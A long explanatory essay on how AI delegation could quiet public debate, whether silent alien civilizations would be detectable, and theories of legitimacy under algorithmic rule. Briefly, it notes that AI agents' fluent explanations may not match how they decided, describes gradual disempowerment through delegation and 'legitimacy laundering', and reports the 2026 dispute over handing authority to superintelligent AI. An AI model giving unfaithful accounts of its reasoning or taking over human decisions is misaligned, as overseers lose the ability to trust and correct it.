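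Suppose 1,000 residents write 100 words each about a new road, and software condenses the 100,000 words to 500. If space in the summary follows frequency, a point that three people made gets a word and a half, even if they are the only ones who noticed that the road cuts off a wheelchair route. Points made by so few people are common in practice. Among provisions of federal rules that attract any comment, the median number of comments is two.

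Noveck wants summaries to be faithful, preserve disagreement, link to the original comments, be open to challenge by the people they represent, and connect clearly to decisions. The links seem the most useful, since they let a resident check whether the summary kept her point. RadicalxChange favours software that looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree, so that 10,000 letters making the same point count as one view. This protects minorities from being drowned out, but it also ignores that 10,000 people, if they were real, cared enough to write.

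The essay's scenario for friends is a delegate that reads its owner's thoughts. The essay cites a decoder from the University of Texas at Austin, which Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published in 2023. Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a stand-in for brain activity. The researchers used the recordings to predict how each person's brain would respond to any phrase. A small language model then proposed wordings for each new scan, and the program kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan.

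The decoder recovered the gist of a story more often than its words. When a speaker said she didn't have her driving licence yet, it produced a sentence about someone who had not started learning to drive. It worked less well on stories that volunteers told in their heads, and they could defeat it by thinking about something else. In 2025 Tang and Huth adapted a decoder trained on other people, which cut the scanning needed for a new person to about an hour, the figure in the essay.

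More recent work tries to improve the language model or avoid the large scanner. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Marhoefer and Pinero (2026) connected brain scans to a newer model, Llama 3.2, to test whether older language models were limiting decoders. *SENSE* (2026) uses scalp electrodes and retrieves likely words instead of generating text directly. Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes sentences as people type them, but in 2025 tests it got about a third of the characters wrong with a magnetic scanner and about two thirds with scalp electrodes. A better language model makes the output more fluent whether or not it is more accurate, so readable sentences are poor evidence that a decoder has identified what the person was thinking.

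These systems decode language that a person is hearing, typing or deliberately imagining. The essay's delegate would also have to predict how its owner would react to news she has not heard. A complete record of her past thoughts would not be enough for this, because she might change her mind. Brain implants decode speech more reliably, but their main use so far has been to help paralysed people communicate, which adds to human talk. Conversation could go quiet without any of this technology, because an ordinary AI system with access to someone's messages could write replies that friends would accept.

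### Effort as a signal

The essay's own objection to its silent world is that, in live talk, "the friction was the signal". Friction plays a similar role in politics. Kreps and Kriner (2023) point out in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that elected officials have long used letters to judge which voters care most about an issue, and that AI makes this signal misleading.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a planned road. Fifty of them would give up £30 worth of time to stop it, and another 600 would give up £2. If writing a letter takes an hour worth £15, the council receives 50 letters, all from people who care a great deal. If an agent writes each letter for 12p, the council receives 650 and cannot tell which 50 came from the people who care most. It still learns how many people object at all, but only if the letters come from real residents.

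The effort people put into commenting also depends on things other than concern, such as free time. A nurse who works nights may care more than anyone and never have a free hour. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) cites a study of 115 California cities, which found that people who speak at public hearings are older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own homes than their neighbours. Making comments harder to send would make effort a sign of concern again, but it would also bring back this bias. Checking that each comment comes from a different resident would exclude many of the fakes without requiring anyone to write well.

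People can also move their effort to places where software helps less. In November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and, by an unofficial count, chose to limit development in 40. Residents had put most of them on the ballot by petition. In Palm Beach County, Florida, commissioners rejected a data centre 5–1 after a meeting of more than 12 hours. Sanchez calls the ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, since each voter is registered and counts once.

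Friends may value a message partly because it took some thought. If so, a greeting from an agent is worth less to them, and they have a reason to keep calling each other. The essay's argument therefore weakens its forecast, provided people can tell which messages came from an agent.

### Louder in total, weaker in effect

A society can grow louder while human argument matters less, and this has already happened without AI. In 2017 the US communications regulator received about 25 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, many of them copies of campaign templates, and it repealed the rules anyway. That number is more than half of the 42.3 million comments on federal rules that Spangher and colleagues collected for the ten years to 2026.

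Spangher and colleagues also provide a starting point for the third count. When agencies rewrote part of a proposed rule, they adopted wording from about 11% of the comments linked to that part, compared with 26% when they added something new. These rates leave out comments on parts that did not change, and shared wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. Still, researchers could repeat the measurement every few years.

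A falling adoption rate would not by itself show that people had lost influence. If an agency adopts 20 suggestions from 100 comments and later 20 from 300, the rate drops from 20% to under 7%, but people have changed the rule as much as before. Stronger evidence would be that, across comparable rules, fewer changes per rule traced back to arguments from identifiable people while total comments kept rising. Researchers would also have to count the decisions that agencies had stopped opening to public comment, because those would not appear in the data.

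## Whether such a civilization would be hard to detect from space

Researchers can trace comments to decisions on Earth, but not on a planet around another star. From that far away, astronomers mainly look for signals, which are radio waves or light that carry information, and waste heat, which is the warmth machines give off as they work. Good engineering can make signals very hard to notice, but it does much less to hide heat.

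### Signals that resemble noise

Because English is predictable, a computer can shrink a text considerably without losing any information. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that a message coded with perfect efficiency looks random to anyone who doesn't know the code, because the sender could have used any detectable pattern to shorten the message further.

Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extended this result to radio waves and light. They supposed that a sender has a fixed amount of energy for each message and wants to convey as much information as possible. Shannon's measure of information is

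S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of sending message i. Physicists use the same formula for entropy, and they already knew which light has the most entropy for its energy. It is black-body radiation, the smooth mix of wavelengths that a warm object gives off. The most efficient transmission must therefore have that spectrum too, and a listener without the code could not tell it from the glow of a warm object. A sender with more power would simply look hotter.

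To pass for ordinary black-body radiation, a signal needs both a perfect code and a receiver that records the direction or position of every photon, which most receivers can't do. If the sender encodes nothing in direction, or broadcasts without knowing where the receivers are, the most efficient signal has a different spectrum, which an outsider could easily distinguish from that of an ordinary black body. Lachmann and colleagues call their argument a thought experiment and don't explain how to build such a transmitter. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) adds that some frequencies travel poorly through the thin matter between the stars. An efficient sender would skip them, leaving sharp edges in the spectrum where a natural source would fade gradually.

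Ordinary engineering can make signals faint without any such perfection. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, uses Shannon's formula for the most information a channel can carry each second,

C = B log₂(1 + P/N),

where B is the range of frequencies, P the signal's power and N the power of the noise. When signal and noise are equally strong, each hertz of B carries 1 bit a second. Carrying 10 bits would take a signal 1,023 times as strong as the noise. An efficient sender therefore prefers a weak signal spread over many frequencies, which is harder for a stranger to pick out.

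Aiming a signal also makes it harder to detect. A beam that covers a millionth of the sky needs only a millionth of a broadcast's power to deliver the same signal strength to a receiver, and an observer in a random direction has a one-in-a-million chance of being in its path. Fibre-optic cables leak almost nothing into space.

According to *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026), a small number of powerful analogue transmitters dominated Earth's radio emissions from about 1930 to 1990. Since then, large numbers of weak, directional digital devices have dominated instead. This made Earth harder to recognise by its radio signals, even as people began sending each other far more messages through email, mobile phones and social networks. Simulations suggest that a sufficiently advanced receiver could still detect the combined signal from Earth's phone networks and radar.

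A civilization that wanted to attract attention would squeeze its signal into a very short burst or a very narrow range of frequencies. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) describes these as the usual proposals for standing out against noise. But Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, points out that intelligent species might prefer to be discreet in case advertising themselves is dangerous.

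### Heat is harder to hide

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, even when the work is useful. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) considers two ways around this, storing the energy or beaming it away. It concludes that neither could handle a star's whole output indefinitely.

This is a problem for *The Last Conversation*, which expects a civilization to fall silent as it climbs the Kardashev scale. Every step up means more power and therefore more heat. If the 10¹⁶ watts of a Type I civilization came from new sources on the ground, they would add about 20 watts to each of Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming from such heat as

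ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1],

where Q is the added heat per square metre, T₀ the starting temperature (288 kelvin), S the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and A the share that the planet reflects (0.3). With Q at 20, the answer is between 5 and 6 °C, before feedbacks such as melting ice. Today Q is only 0.04, compared with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases that people have added. But if energy use kept growing at the 2% a year typical of the industrial era, humanity would reach Type I in a little over 300 years. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make the world's biodiversity collapse.

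That calculation applies to sources such as nuclear fuel, whose energy would not otherwise have been released. Most sunlight turns into heat anyway, so solar panels add heat only by absorbing light that the planet would have reflected. If the panels were perfectly black and perfectly efficient, the extra heat would be 30% of the power they supplied. For a Type I civilization, that would add 6 watts of heat per square metre and warm the planet by a little under 2 °C. Panels that captured only a quarter of the light would have to cover four times the area, and the advantage could disappear unless they replaced surfaces that were already dark.

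From another star, even the hotter version of this planet would be very hard to see. Its 10¹⁶ watts are about one 40-billionth of the Sun's output. Garrett expects that new observations of the nearest small stars could detect about 10¹⁸ watts of cold waste heat, still a hundred times the Type I budget. The essay's perfected planet might well escape notice, but only because planets are small compared with stars, and a wasteful planet using the same power would be just as hard to see.

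If a civilization used a large part of a star's output, more efficient computing would change the wavelength of its waste heat more than the amount. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, so a computer at 10 kelvin could do 30 times as much per joule as one at room temperature. Garrett argues that long-lived civilizations might therefore move their computers to the cold outskirts of their planetary systems. But cold surfaces shed heat slowly. Radiating one watt takes a thousandth of a square metre of panel at 300 kelvin and 425 square metres at 12 kelvin. The civilization would need an enormous, cold structure, which would give off as much heat as before but mostly at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and microwaves.

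Garrett acknowledges a serious objection from the astronomer Jason Wright. If building material is scarce, cold computers are an inefficient use of it, because doubling the output of a complete shell around a star takes 16 times the mass. A civilization would then run warmer computers, whose waste heat would show up in the infrared, where astronomers have done most of their searching.

### What infrared searches have found

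These searches mostly look for Dyson spheres, swarms of solar collectors around a star, which the physicist Freeman Dyson described in 1960. The collectors would dim the star's visible light and give off the absorbed energy as infrared. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years for this pattern and found seven candidates, all small, cool stars. Infrared made up between 7% and 17% of their light. Later work added three more.

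Astronomers then observed two of the candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report in a later *Project Hephaistos* paper that the extra infrared came from a background galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. WISE, the older telescope used in the original search, had blurred each star and galaxy together. Another *Project Hephaistos* paper (2026) now treats background galaxies as the leading explanation for all ten candidates. No candidate signal from radio searches has held up either, according to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025).

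The same approach works for whole galaxies. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 nearby galaxies and found that adding Dyson spheres to the model didn't better explain the light from any of them. In the typical galaxy that had stopped forming stars and had no bright central black hole, warm swarms could be capturing at most 0.3% of the starlight. Lacki had earlier searched about three million galaxies for any that were entirely enclosed in cold material, and found none.

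These results are strong evidence against civilizations that use most of a galaxy's energy, at least nearby. They provide little evidence about smaller ones, because 0.3% of the starlight in a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way is the output of roughly 100 million Suns. Curtis and colleagues' limit also covers only swarms warmer than about 100 kelvin, so it would not apply to Garrett's cold computers.

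### Rival explanations of a silent sky

Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that civilizations may be common and long-lived but detectable only briefly. In this model, a civilization's technological level K grows exponentially at a rate α, and our instruments can detect it only between a lower level and an upper one. The detection window therefore lasts

τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max / K_min).

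Garrett guesses that a technology improves a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, which takes about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every century, that period lasts 2,000 years. If it doubles every five years, perhaps because of AI, the period lasts 100 years, and if it doubles every year, 20 years.

The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are guesses because nobody has a unit for measuring a whole civilization's technology. Garrett also accepts that old beacons could outlast the society that built them. Large structures would keep giving off heat whatever technology they contained, so even on this account a civilization that used a star's worth of power should stay visible.

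Ćirković argues that advanced civilizations will care more about optimising than expanding. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he contrasts an "empire-state" that spreads across the galaxy with a compact "city-state" that perfects its use of local resources. He compares visible waste to light pollution, which reveals Earth's cities from afar because badly designed lamps throw light into the sky. We should therefore expect to detect wasteful civilizations before efficient ones.

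This comes closest to the essay's picture. It works well for stray light and radio but less well for heat, because even a perfectly aimed street lamp warms the street. Ćirković's city-states also use all the energy of their planetary systems, which makes them Type II civilizations. Unless they found somewhere to put that energy, they would glow about as brightly as a star, though perhaps at wavelengths that few people have searched.

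*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) summarises another explanation, Sergey Popov's proposal that civilizations will hand increasingly complex decisions to AI, which will see no point in expanding across the galaxy for prestige or romance. A parliament could reach the same conclusion, so we could not tell from an unsettled galaxy who had decided against settling it.

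Ivliev disagrees that rational machines would stay at home, because they might want backups elsewhere in case of disaster. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, which a Type I civilization uses in less than a hundredth of a second. Such probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. They would be small, mostly dormant and hard to spot. Ivliev thinks nobody has found one most likely because no old civilization within reach of us ever reached the stage of sending them. The theory is hard to test, because finding nothing is consistent with both well-hidden probes and no probes.

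Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, ask why humans appeared so early. If intelligent life needs several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear much later than we did. They propose that "loud" civilizations spread quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and leave no room for latecomers. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume.

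We would not see loud civilizations, which visibly change the regions they occupy, because they expand at more than half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, suppose one starts a billion light-years away and spreads at 90% of light speed. Its first light takes a billion years to reach us, and its frontier arrives only 110 million years later. The civilization therefore already occupies most of the places its light has reached. On this account, quiet civilizations are rare too. Unless they outnumber loud ones by more than 10,000 to one, we should not expect our galaxy to have ever had one besides us. These numbers depend heavily on how many unlikely steps life needs and on the assumption that we would notice a changed region of sky.

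| Account | What searches should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Garrett | Very few radio signals, but lasting waste heat from any large structures | Many civilizations that have used similar radio transmitters for thousands of years |
| Ćirković | No galactic empires, and compact civilizations that are hard to notice | Galaxies that civilizations have rebuilt from end to end |
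| Ivliev | No galaxy-wide engineering, and at most a few small probes near us | An old, expanding civilization that gives off large amounts of heat |
| Hanson and colleagues | Nothing for a very long time, then huge changed regions of sky | Signals from several civilizations in our own galaxy |

Each account could be true whether or not a civilization's members still debate with one another. Suppose two planets have identical cables, transmitters and power stations, but the cables on one carry parliamentary debates and phone calls, while those on the other carry only deals between machines. Both planets leak the same faint radio noise and give off the same heat, so an astronomer who detected neither could not tell which one's inhabitants still held debates.

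## What would happen to democratic and institutional legitimacy

The inhabitants of the two planets would know which one still held debates. Even if the machine-run planet were just as rich, safe and healthy as the other, its people might still object that nobody had the right to govern them this way. That is a complaint about legitimacy, and philosophers disagree about what would answer it.

### Three views of legitimacy

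In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) sorts theories of legitimacy into three families. Pure instrumentalists think a decision-making procedure is legitimate solely because of its results, such as less crime or better health. Pure proceduralists doubt that anyone can know the ideal result beforehand, so they judge the procedure by its own virtues, such as whether the people it affects can understand it and contribute to it. Mixed theories consider both the results and the procedure's own virtues.

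Instrumentalists judge a government's legitimacy by its results. If machines governed better than a parliament, instrumentalists would consider their rule more legitimate than a democracy's, and would consider public quiet harmless unless the lack of argument made the results worse. Proceduralists would say that a machine-governed society lost its legitimacy when citizens could no longer follow or influence decisions, even if everyone was better off. On a mixed view, legitimacy depends on how much say people lose and what they get for it. Halving cancer deaths might justify giving up some influence over how hospitals set priorities, but saving each patient a minute in the waiting room would not.

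Danaher prefers the mixed view because both pure ones lead to odd conclusions. If only results mattered, as instrumentalists hold, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, and if only procedure mattered, a respectful process would be legitimate even when it plainly led to disaster. An instrumentalist can reply that a witness's suffering is also a result, but on the mixed view the suffering counts however we classify it. However, the mixed view doesn't specify how to weigh results against procedure, so two people who both hold it can still disagree completely about a society run by machines.

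### From rule by experts to rule by algorithms

The philosopher David Estlund worked out where a concern for good results might lead. Estlund's term for rule by the knowledgeable is epistocracy, and the argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produced them, and we should judge the legitimacy of public decision-making by those outcomes.
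2. In any society, some people know better than others how to reach them.
3. If such people exist, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when they have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when authority rests with a knowledgeable elite.

Anyone who thinks a famine counts against a government accepts something like the first premise. The second is easy to believe about vaccine safety but harder to believe about whether an old wood is worth more than a bypass. Estlund rejects the third, because knowing more does not by itself give anyone the right to command. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. Coercive authority needs a justification that the people under it can understand and accept, and an expert's superior knowledge may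 not provide one.

Danaher extends the argument from experts to algorithms, which a society might also prefer because they seem better at finding the right answer. The result is algocracy, government organised by algorithms that structure and limit how people can take part. This can happen without a machine seizing power. A tax office whose software picks people to audit is already partly algocratic, whether officials order each search, supervise the software or leave everything to it.

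Much of the public debate about such systems concerns what Danaher calls hiddenness, the covert collection of people's data without their consent. A separate problem is opacity, which means that people cannot understand the reasoning behind a decision. A city could address hiddenness by asking every resident's permission before installing a microphone, but the residents might still not understand how its software turned the recordings into noise limits.

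Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits people's ability to take part in decision-making and understand it, and legitimate decision-making has to allow both. He gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each new item wherever there is space. A cookbook may end up beside a phone charger, and workers need the software to find either of them. They know what the system is for, and it wastes less space than tidy shelves, but nobody can follow in detail how it works. Governments could gradually reach the same position by adopting one useful system after another.

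Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than roughly what each system is for, because people who live under coercive rules should be able to examine and criticise the factors behind them. That is difficult when companies and governments keep their software secret, when programs learn their own rules from data, and when each program depends on many others. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017) replies that many official systems use simpler models that people can read, such as decision trees, and that researchers have promising ways to explain individual outputs of complex ones. This was a good reply for the software of the time, but it works less well for today's AI agents, which run on very large neural networks. An agent can explain its decisions in fluent English, but the explanation may not match the process that produced them.

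### Why Danaher finds no good remedy

One response is to resist such systems by blocking or dismantling them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because the technology is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it. The more important objection is moral, since a society that dismantled its algorithms would have to give up real benefits. Software can help an understaffed tax office catch evaders, and the taxes pay for services that everyone uses. It may also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that some of the unease about it may come from a majority whom human discretion favours. Danaher does not fully accept this, because programmers can build their biases into software.

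The alternative is accommodation, which means keeping the systems and finding another way for people to take part. The obvious way is human review, which European law has required for some automated decisions since 1995. But a reviewer may not understand the software, and if only a few specialists can, citizens have to trust them. Rule by algorithm then becomes rule by experts, which Estlund had already argued against.

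The other proposals would help citizens directly. Drugs or implants might make people better reasoners, as Danaher had suggested in 2013, but even a population of geniuses could not work through billions of data points. Citizens could record officials as closely as officials record them, but that would give them more data without helping them understand it. Or each citizen could have a personal AI system to explain the other AI systems, much like the agents in Krier's proposal for neighbours. Danaher expects governments and large companies to have better systems and more data than any individual, and people to defer to their own assistants. His example is chess, where teams of people and computers then played better than either alone, but top players were too inclined to overrule the machine. A human partner now adds little to the best chess programs.

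Danaher allows that several of these measures together might be enough. The pessimism also depends on a standard that democracies have never met. Most voters could not explain how officials forecast inflation or test a bridge design, and they rely on experts for both. Danaher regards this reliance as a compromise that we should escape if we can. But if relying on experts has not already made democracies illegitimate, relying on algorithms may not either, and the question becomes what kind of reliance is acceptable.

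### One city, two diagnoses

In a hypothetical city, software resets the noise limit and the traffic charge on each of the 1,000 streets every minute, which makes 1.44 million noise limits a day. The software uses several hundred measurements to predict where noise will do the most harm, and residents sleep better. At 10:46 one evening, the limit outside a café drops from 60 to 52 decibels. At 10:47 a sensor records 56, and the software fines the owner £200.

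By Danaher's argument, the city has a problem even if the fine is accurate, because the owner can neither understand nor influence the factors that set the limit. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that this oversimplifies, and that opacity can make government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. On that view, the owner's real complaints are that she had no chance to learn of the new limit before breaking it, cannot check the sensor and has nobody to appeal to. The city could resolve these complaints by displaying the current limit on the street, allowing ten minutes' grace, publishing the sensor's records and letting a tribunal cancel fines, even though the prediction model would be as opaque as before.

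Volkov also argues that the usual standards of legitimacy apply with less force to algorithmic decision-makers. An official who conceals the reasons for a decision breaks a duty to the public, but algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate therefore needs a new argument, though this does not show that such rule is legitimate. The claim makes little difference in the city, where an elected council installed the software and cannot escape its own duties by acting through a program, but it would matter more in a society with no people left in charge.

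*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues, against Volkov, that opacity is itself a defect. It holds that legitimacy depends on whether people can recognise power as rightfully exercised, and that even an accurate decision looks arbitrary if they can't tell why a system made it.

Volkov's diagnosis fits the fine better than it fits the making of the rule, because each of the owner's complaints has a specific remedy that doesn't require her to understand the model. Suppose people in one district notice that their limits are always looser than everyone else's. This is because the software has learned that they rarely complain, but nobody at the city knows it. Each limit is on display and every fine is correct, so an appeal would fail. To argue for a different rule, the residents need to know what the current one is based on. The city could tell the café owner that she would have avoided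 the fine at 52 decibels, but that would not help the residents. *Beyond transparency* argues that both explanations of this kind and published technical details leave citizens dependent on experts and officials.

In August 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to grade pupils whose A-level exams had been cancelled. It published more than 300 pages on the method, and the basic idea was easy to grasp, since a pupil's grade depended partly on how earlier pupils at the same school had done. Nearly 40% of grades came out lower than teachers had recommended, and the government abandoned the model within a week. Pupils objected because they understood the rule well enough to see what was wrong with it. The case supports Volkov, because the model was unfair without being secret, and also Danaher, because understanding the rule allowed people to defeat it.

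### The argument from time

Even if residents understood the city's rules, they would need time to argue about them. The political theorist Scheuerman worried about this in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), long before AI agents. He describes three kinds of acceleration: technology works and improves faster, jobs and social arrangements change within a generation instead of between generations, and people fit more into each day.

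A written constitution is supposed to last indefinitely, so its drafters have to guess what the future will need. The faster society changes, the sooner their guesses go out of date. Formal amendment gives the public a large part in the change but usually takes years, so a fast-changing society adapts in less democratic ways. The United States has ratified only one constitutional amendment since 1971, and Congress had proposed that one in 1789. Over the same period, judges and presidents have changed much of how the country works.

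In a 2004 book, Scheuerman applied the same reasoning to the branches of government. Constitutional designers expected the executive to act quickly and legislatures and courts to take their time. When everything speeds up, the executive seems to be the only branch that can keep pace, and power moves toward it. Scheuerman returned to the problem in *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024). Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* says that governments increasingly sideline parliaments and courts because these institutions slow decisions down, and gives pandemic responses as an example of the pressure to act quickly.

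AI could worsen the mismatch between the pace of legislation and the pace of technological change. The EU's AI Act took 37 months from proposal to final approval. If companies release a new generation of models every six months, at least six generations would come out while a law like that was being passed. A minister with emergency powers could act in a week. Voters may well prefer this in a crisis, which is part of the problem, because each transfer of power can be popular and still leave the legislature with less to decide.

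In *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, Saward (2015) thinks this argument gives too much weight to speed and too little to what politicians and citizens can do about it. Governments manage to regulate some fast things, such as private investment, but struggle with slow ones, such as ageing populations and global warming. Leaders also influence how fast politics feels. For example, a mayor can promise immediate action in public while consulting widely in private. According to Saward, critics such as Scheuerman overlook other designs for democracy because they mostly have the liberal representative state in mind.

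On this view, people can design the tempo of a democracy. Saward lists devices such as parliamentary committees that ministers can't hurry, fixed pauses for public comment or pilot projects, referendums in several stages, and a body that represents future generations. Some of these already exist. In the imagined city, the software could adjust limits every minute while the council reconsidered the formula behind them twice a year.

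This is a good reply to the claim that fast technology makes slow politics impossible. It is weaker against the worry about competition, because even if people could design a slower democracy, those in power might not want one. An executive that has gained power from a series of emergencies has little reason to return it. Saward acknowledges that building a democracy takes much more than a good design.

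### Acceptance and the legitimacy paradox

In a 2020 experiment, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich gave 572 people one of three descriptions of decision-making in the European Union, in which politicians decided alone, an AI system decided alone, or they decided together. People considered decision-making most open to citizens when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and the results about the same whether politicians decided alone or with AI. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

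Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) gave people short invented cases that varied in what was at stake, what data the decision-maker used, whether a person oversaw the algorithm and how often it made mistakes. The importance of the decision affected how legitimate people found automation. Human oversight made an algorithm seem more legitimate, especially for serious matters such as parole and health care, even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. People also judged human decision-makers more harshly than algorithms for the same mistakes.

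Both experiments used imagined decisions and predate the AI agents people use today, so current attitudes may differ. They also measured acceptance, which differs from legitimacy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises earlier work for confusing the two. People might accept an unjust ruler out of habit, or reject a fair court because they dislike a verdict. A survey can show whether people would put up with a machine's decision, which helps predict what will happen. It can't show whether the machine had any right to make that decision.

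The gap between acceptance and legitimacy could widen as machines take over more decisions. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox". Institutions delegate partly because a system that follows a stated objective looks more neutral than an official using personal judgment. That impression is strongest in fields too complicated for anyone to check, so people trust the system most where they have the least evidence that it is trustworthy. Sahoo adds that a formal right to object can make this worse through "legitimacy laundering". If AI systems review the objections and almost none succeed, the procedure reassures people without protecting them.

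Waldman and Martin's results give some support to these conjectures about the future. If a human overseer makes error-prone decisions seem acceptable, an institution can gain trust by adding an overseer, even if it still makes as many mistakes.

Sahoo's simulation adds much less. It assumes that people's ability to contest AI decisions, C, changes each year according to

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08·D − 0.09·U),

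where D is the share of decisions delegated and U is 1 if people's ability goes unused and 0 otherwise. With complete delegation and no use, the ability falls by 17% a year and loses more than half its value in four years. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so C can never rise, and any steady level of delegation eventually drives it to zero. The model's collapse is therefore built into its assumptions. Skills do fade when people stop using them, but pilots practise in simulators for that reason, and governments could pay officials to practise too.

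### Courts, agencies and companies

Voters do not elect most of the people who make decisions about them. Judges, officials and managers have authority largely because they have to give reasons and answer for what they do.

Courts have already had to deal with software whose workings they can't see. In Wisconsin, a judge cited a computer-generated risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison, although neither Loomis nor his lawyer could examine how the program had calculated it. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 because the score had not been the deciding factor, and required warnings about the limits of such scores. This rule is sensible as long as judges have reasons of their own. A judge who came to rely on the score could still write an opinion giving other reasons, and an appeal court would have trouble detecting that reliance.

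*The contractual vacuum* (2026) describes a related problem that arises when government agencies buy AI systems. Administrative law assumes that an agency has the records and reasons behind its decisions, but much of this may remain with the vendor, leaving the agency responsible for decisions it may be unable to explain. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped a system for detecting welfare fraud because it intruded on private life without enough transparency. That year, the Court of Appeal in England also ruled that police in South Wales had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because they had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sex bias.

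Both courts found that a public body had not met its own duties, and neither needed to understand the software in detail to do so. As Volkov's argument would suggest, courts can protect people from opaque systems by enforcing specific duties on those who use them. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (2026) reports that many scholars want agencies to keep records that let someone trace a decision afterwards. But courts hear only the cases that people bring, and a single case may take years. The imagined city would set more than a billion noise limits in that time.

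*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI has only the legitimacy it borrows from the institution that uses it and from a reputation for objectivity. When the system fails and nobody can defend its decisions, the harm extends beyond the single case to the institution's own authority.

Customers and employees can usually leave a company, so companies need less justification, but they too have to answer for their decisions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, despite the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Directors also have duties to shareholders. In 1985 Delaware's supreme court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute presentation. The price, $55 a share, was well above the market price,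 but the directors had not informed themselves properly. Delaware soon let companies protect directors from such damages, which weakened the threat, but the principle still matters for boards that use AI, because a good result does not excuse directors who approved a deal without understanding it.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how far delegation to AI should go. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios, based on people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. The report also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to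 AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither man named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

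Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post that Castro quotes, he wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-government. He opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its report.

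Some critics were not persuaded. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that a handover is deeply unpopular and a poor solution, but have no better plan. Mowshowitz knows of only one better alternative, which is not to build superintelligent AI at all.

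In their public statements, Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject handing society over to AI. Amodei's position is close to the mixed view of legitimacy, because he values the lives that automation could save but will not give up self-government for efficiency. His distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but hard to apply. Lowering one café's noise limit for an hour is a task, but setting 1.44 million limits a day determines which neighbourhoods sleep well and which businesses survive, and a council that did this by hand would call it governing. A city could move from the first to the second without ever voting on whether AI should govern in this way.

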